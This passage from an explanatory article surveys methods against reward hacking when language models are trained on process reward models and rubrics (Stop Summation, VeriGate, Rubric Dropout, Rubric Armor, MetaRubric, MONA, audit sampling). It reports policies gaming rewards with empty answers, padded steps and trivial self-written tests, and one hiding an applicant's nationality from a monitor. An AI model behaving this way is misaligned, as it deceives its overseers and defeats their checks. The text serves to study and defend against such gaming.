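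*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how the sum goes wrong in one attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only discuss the problem. The other six try to solve it, and the first mistake is in step 5.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
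| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing makes the three opening steps more likely and all the others less likely, so the policy learns to discuss problems without solving them. Minimum-based credit depends on the worst step instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

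$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

By this rule, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get 0. Cheng and colleagues train with a smoothed version that multiplies each score by a weight before summing:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i .$$

Low scores get the largest weights, and as $\tau$ shrinks the result approaches the strict rule. The table uses $\tau = 1$. Every step becomes less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

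With summed credit, the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average score on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With minimum-based credit and no answer checking, the average rose to about 48%, the same as with rewards for final answers alone. (Cheng and colleagues report 49.3%, but their five scores average 48.3%.)

Minimum-based credit delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. At step 270, the policy started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and every experiment that relied on the PRM alone ended in gaming. The PRM processes steps in order, so its scores can't reflect that nothing will follow. Taking the minimum therefore doesn't fix the weakness that Tiwari and colleagues' one-sentence policy exploited.

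Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, though the averages of two other base models also rose by 2 to 3 points.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the sum but change what it adds up. Their conditional reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is $r_t = \ln(1 - h_t)$, so the total is

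$$r_1 + \dots + r_T = \ln\big[(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)\big],$$

the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution ends in the right answer. If the model gives the three steps of Ana's pencil problem $h = 0.05$, $0.8$ and $0.1$, the rewards are −0.05, −1.61 and −0.11, and the estimated probability is 0.17. An extra step can never raise the total.

The formula resembles the product that Lightman and colleagues used for ranking, but here the reward model trains on the product to predict whether the final answer is right. It also trains on labels that mark the first wrong step. When the reward model picked one of 128 solutions, its choice was right 38.2% of the time with none of these labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them.

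In reinforcement learning without answer checks, the conditional model beat minimum-based credit on five of six mathematics tests and beat rewards for final answers on all six. Policies trained on two older kinds of PRM began producing long, repetitive text, and their rewards rose as their accuracy fell. But the conditional model's total depends on accurate estimates of $h_t$, and a policy can still exploit a step that the model wrongly rates as safe. The right answer is also still reachable after an empty opening sentence, so the formula does not clearly rule out stopping there, although Zhang and colleagues' policies did not collapse in this way.

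### Letting a verified answer overrule the steps

A common training method has the policy attempt each problem several times, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight of eight attempts with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$.

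*VeriGate* uses a PRM only for the problems where every attempt fails. Let $s_{i,k}$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of attempt $i$, and let $C_{i,j} = s_{i,j} + s_{i,j+1} + \dots$ be the sum from step $j$ onwards. The credit for step $j$ is

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \text{the usual credit for the final answer} & \text{if some attempts are right and some wrong} \\[2pt] \dfrac{C_{i,j} - \text{mean}(C)}{\text{sd}(C)} & \text{if all attempts are wrong.} \end{cases}$$

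Subtracting the mean removes one way to game the PRM. If a stylistic habit adds the same amount to $C$ for every attempt in the group, the credit doesn't change. But a habit that appears in only some of the attempts still raises the credit for those attempts.

Summing from each step onwards also brings back the incentive to pad. Suppose one failed attempt has two steps and another has four, and the PRM gives every step 0.6. The sums are 1.2 and 0.6 for the short attempt and 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 for the long one, with a mean of 1.3. Only the first two steps of the long attempt are above the mean and get positive credit, although all six steps are equally good.

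The gate itself clearly helps. These are the average accuracies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests, calculated from the separate scores:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step credit, without the gate | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step credit, with the gate | 27.8% |

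For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% with final answers only to 43.6% with *VeriGate*.

The researchers also scored solutions to hard problems with a second PRM that was not used in training. The policy trained on the product of PRM scores got 0.51 from its own PRM and 0.03 from the second. The *VeriGate* policy got 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap is good evidence of less gaming but little evidence of better mathematics, since both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

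The gate limits the damage from marking errors, but it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where PRM scores are least reliable. In *VeriGate*'s own comparison, those scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets. The method also needs an exact check of the answer, which most writing tasks lack. Even an exact check can pass bad work. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the policy began to write long, highly repetitive solutions that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps.

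### Dropping criteria at random

For tasks without an exact check, *Rubric Dropout* varies which criteria count. At each training step, a program drops a random share $f$ of the rubric's criteria, keeping at least three. With $m_k = 1$ for a criterion it keeps and $m_k = 0$ for one it drops, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight and $c_k$ is the judge's yes-or-no mark. All answers to the same question face the same subset, so their scores are comparable.

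Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it changes how steady their lead is. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because a stock phrase satisfies a single heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 6, while the second's usually stays between 2 and 4. Training should reinforce the stock phrase more slowly because its advantage is noisier. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

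The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked the model's answers to separate test questions. Sonnet is the stronger judge, but it costs 20 times as much, which is too expensive for marking every training answer. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages for the same model over steps 400 to 600. "Over-credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

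| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: over-credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the best score. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer able to use the stronger judge would do better to stop training early, since the science run without dropout peaked at 67.5%.

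The medical gains could be due to chance. The researchers ran one medical setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model and half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2% and the second 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The science gain is larger, but it rests on one run per setting.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few were left to cover what makes an answer good. Near-duplicate criteria are a separate problem, because if three of them restate one requirement, dropping each criterion with 50% probability removes all three only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tests dropping similar criteria together, which scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping them separately. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with two runs of each method, and in the earlier pair of runs, dropping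 them separately did better.

Randomly dropping criteria makes it harder to exploit a trick that works on one criterion. It helps much less if the judge makes the same mistake on most criteria, and it doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out.

### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing and vague criteria in a rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. For example, if a rubric asks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the model could answer that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses a mark and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

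Yang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics scored the better of two answers higher. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the model only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer (on one benchmark, they grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66), so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

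Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or formatting. This is indirect evidence of less gaming. The repairs address omissions and loose wording, but only those the attacking model finds. A policy has far more than seven rounds to search for other gaps. The judge's mistakes about defects can also end up in the rubric.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on judges that give credit for content missing from an answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

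To see how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the two judges still gave credit for 93.1% and 95.0% respectively, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference.

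In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion, and the credit is the lowest:

$$\rho_k = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support}).$$

Coverage measures whether the required content is there, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, the credit is at most 0.1. Between stages of training, the method adds weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewrites unclear criteria. It keeps a rewrite only if it improves the judge's agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

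Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with the same basic training method and a fixed judge. The gain over the best of four other training methods was only 0.2 to 1.8 points. In single runs, removing the coverage and support checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical test and 2.6 on another.

MetaRubric addresses marking errors, but a judge that wrongly credits a question as asked may also mark it as covered. Developers would probably also have to repeat the rubric revision for each new policy. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh policy on the finished rubric without revising it further, the policy scored 9.0% on a hard medical test, compared with 8.8% for the untrained model and 13.0% for the full method.

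### Removing the reward for setting up later steps

All these methods try to make the score more accurate. MONA, which trains each step without passing later rewards back, changes what the policy gains from influencing later scores. Ordinary training chooses step $i$ to maximise the left-hand sum, and MONA the right-hand one:

$$\underbrace{r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{r_i + a_i}_{\text{MONA}}$$

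Here $a_i$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be later. Farquhar and colleagues use a formal model of incentives to prove that a policy trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that should pass them. The model earns reward for writing tests that are valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. It also earns reward when its code passes its own tests.

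Suppose a model has to write tests for code that says whether a number is prime, and then write the code. It could test only 4, 6 and 8, none of which is prime. Those tests are correct, so they earn a reward of 1, and code that always prints "no" passes them and earns another 1, for a total of 2. Thorough tests also earn 1, but code that actually checks for primes might pass them only 60% of the time, for an expected total of 1.6. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't count towards the step that wrote the tests, so both sets of tests earn 1, and an overseer who sees that the easy ones are useless can add approval for the thorough ones.

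In ten runs with ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its rewritten version of the application, so that the later decision could use the nationality without a monitor noticing. MONA prevented this too. Both experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how well it works in long tasks.

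The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happened after the step. This rules out labels computed from continuations, because they measure later success. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacks can return when approval depends on outcomes.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes (2023) examined an earlier version of the idea, which he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. He later added a note that people now also call it MONA. In this version, an AI system thinks in isolation, proposes a step, and learns only from occasional audits of its proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes agrees that this avoids reinforcing harmful actions whose effects nobody noticed, but objects that it trains the system to make proposals look better to auditors than they are, so its explanations could gradually turn into subtle manipulation. He considers this much less dangerous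 than learning to seek power in the real world.

The essay's point about hidden computation between visible steps also applies here. If an AI brainstormed privately for five hours before suggesting an email, that would still count as one step, and training would reward any planning that produced a better proposal, including thinking about how the auditors would react.

Byrnes's strongest objection is that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything important, a loss of capability Byrnes calls "potentially infinite". Byrnes ties this objection to a particular expectation about how future AI will work and says it may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues accept a milder version of the objection. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, experts first thought it was a blunder. An overseer scoring moves in advance would have given it a low score,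 so MONA would not have taught AlphaGo to play it.

Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless think MONA could produce systems with strongly superhuman abilities. It should reduce performance only a little where an overseer can recognise a good step but couldn't have found it, and much more where the best steps look like mistakes until the end. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the tasks where MONA would matter most. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the harm it prevents is still limited.

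### Keeping some labels for audits

The audits that Byrnes describes supply the training signal, so the system learns to please the auditors. Developers can instead keep some labels out of training and use them only to check the result. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* and the second PRM in *VeriGate* worked this way. If the rewarded labels improve while the held-out labels get worse, the policy is probably gaming the reward.

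Auditors can also check a random sample of steps. If a solution has $n$ steps, $m$ of them flawed, and an auditor inspects $k$ at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If an auditor inspects 5 of 20 steps at random, the chance of inspecting at least one flawed step is 25% when one step is flawed, 45% when two are and 72% when four are. The auditor also has to recognise the flaw. If they miss one in five of the flaws they inspect, the chance of catching a single flaw falls to 20%.

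A single sample is therefore a poor way to approve a particular solution, but repeated samples are a good way to detect a recurring flaw. If every solution contains one flaw, auditing ten solutions finds at least one flaw with probability $1 - 0.75^{10} = 94\%$. If only 2% of solutions contain one, the chance of finding it falls to 0.5% per audited solution, and a 95% chance of finding any requires auditing about 600 solutions, or 3,000 steps. The steps must also be sampled at random, because an audit can't find a flaw that always falls in steps nobody inspects.

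Held-out labels can reveal marking errors and omissions, but they don't correct them. Developers keep these labels for audits and don't reward the policy for them, so the policy may do poorly on what they measure. A held-out label also has to differ enough from the rewarded ones, because scores on a near-copy will mostly rise with scores on the originals.

Audits lose value when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck. If developers train 20 such models and keep any that pass, the chance of keeping at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Choosing models this way selects for passing the audit, even though the audit labels never entered the reward.
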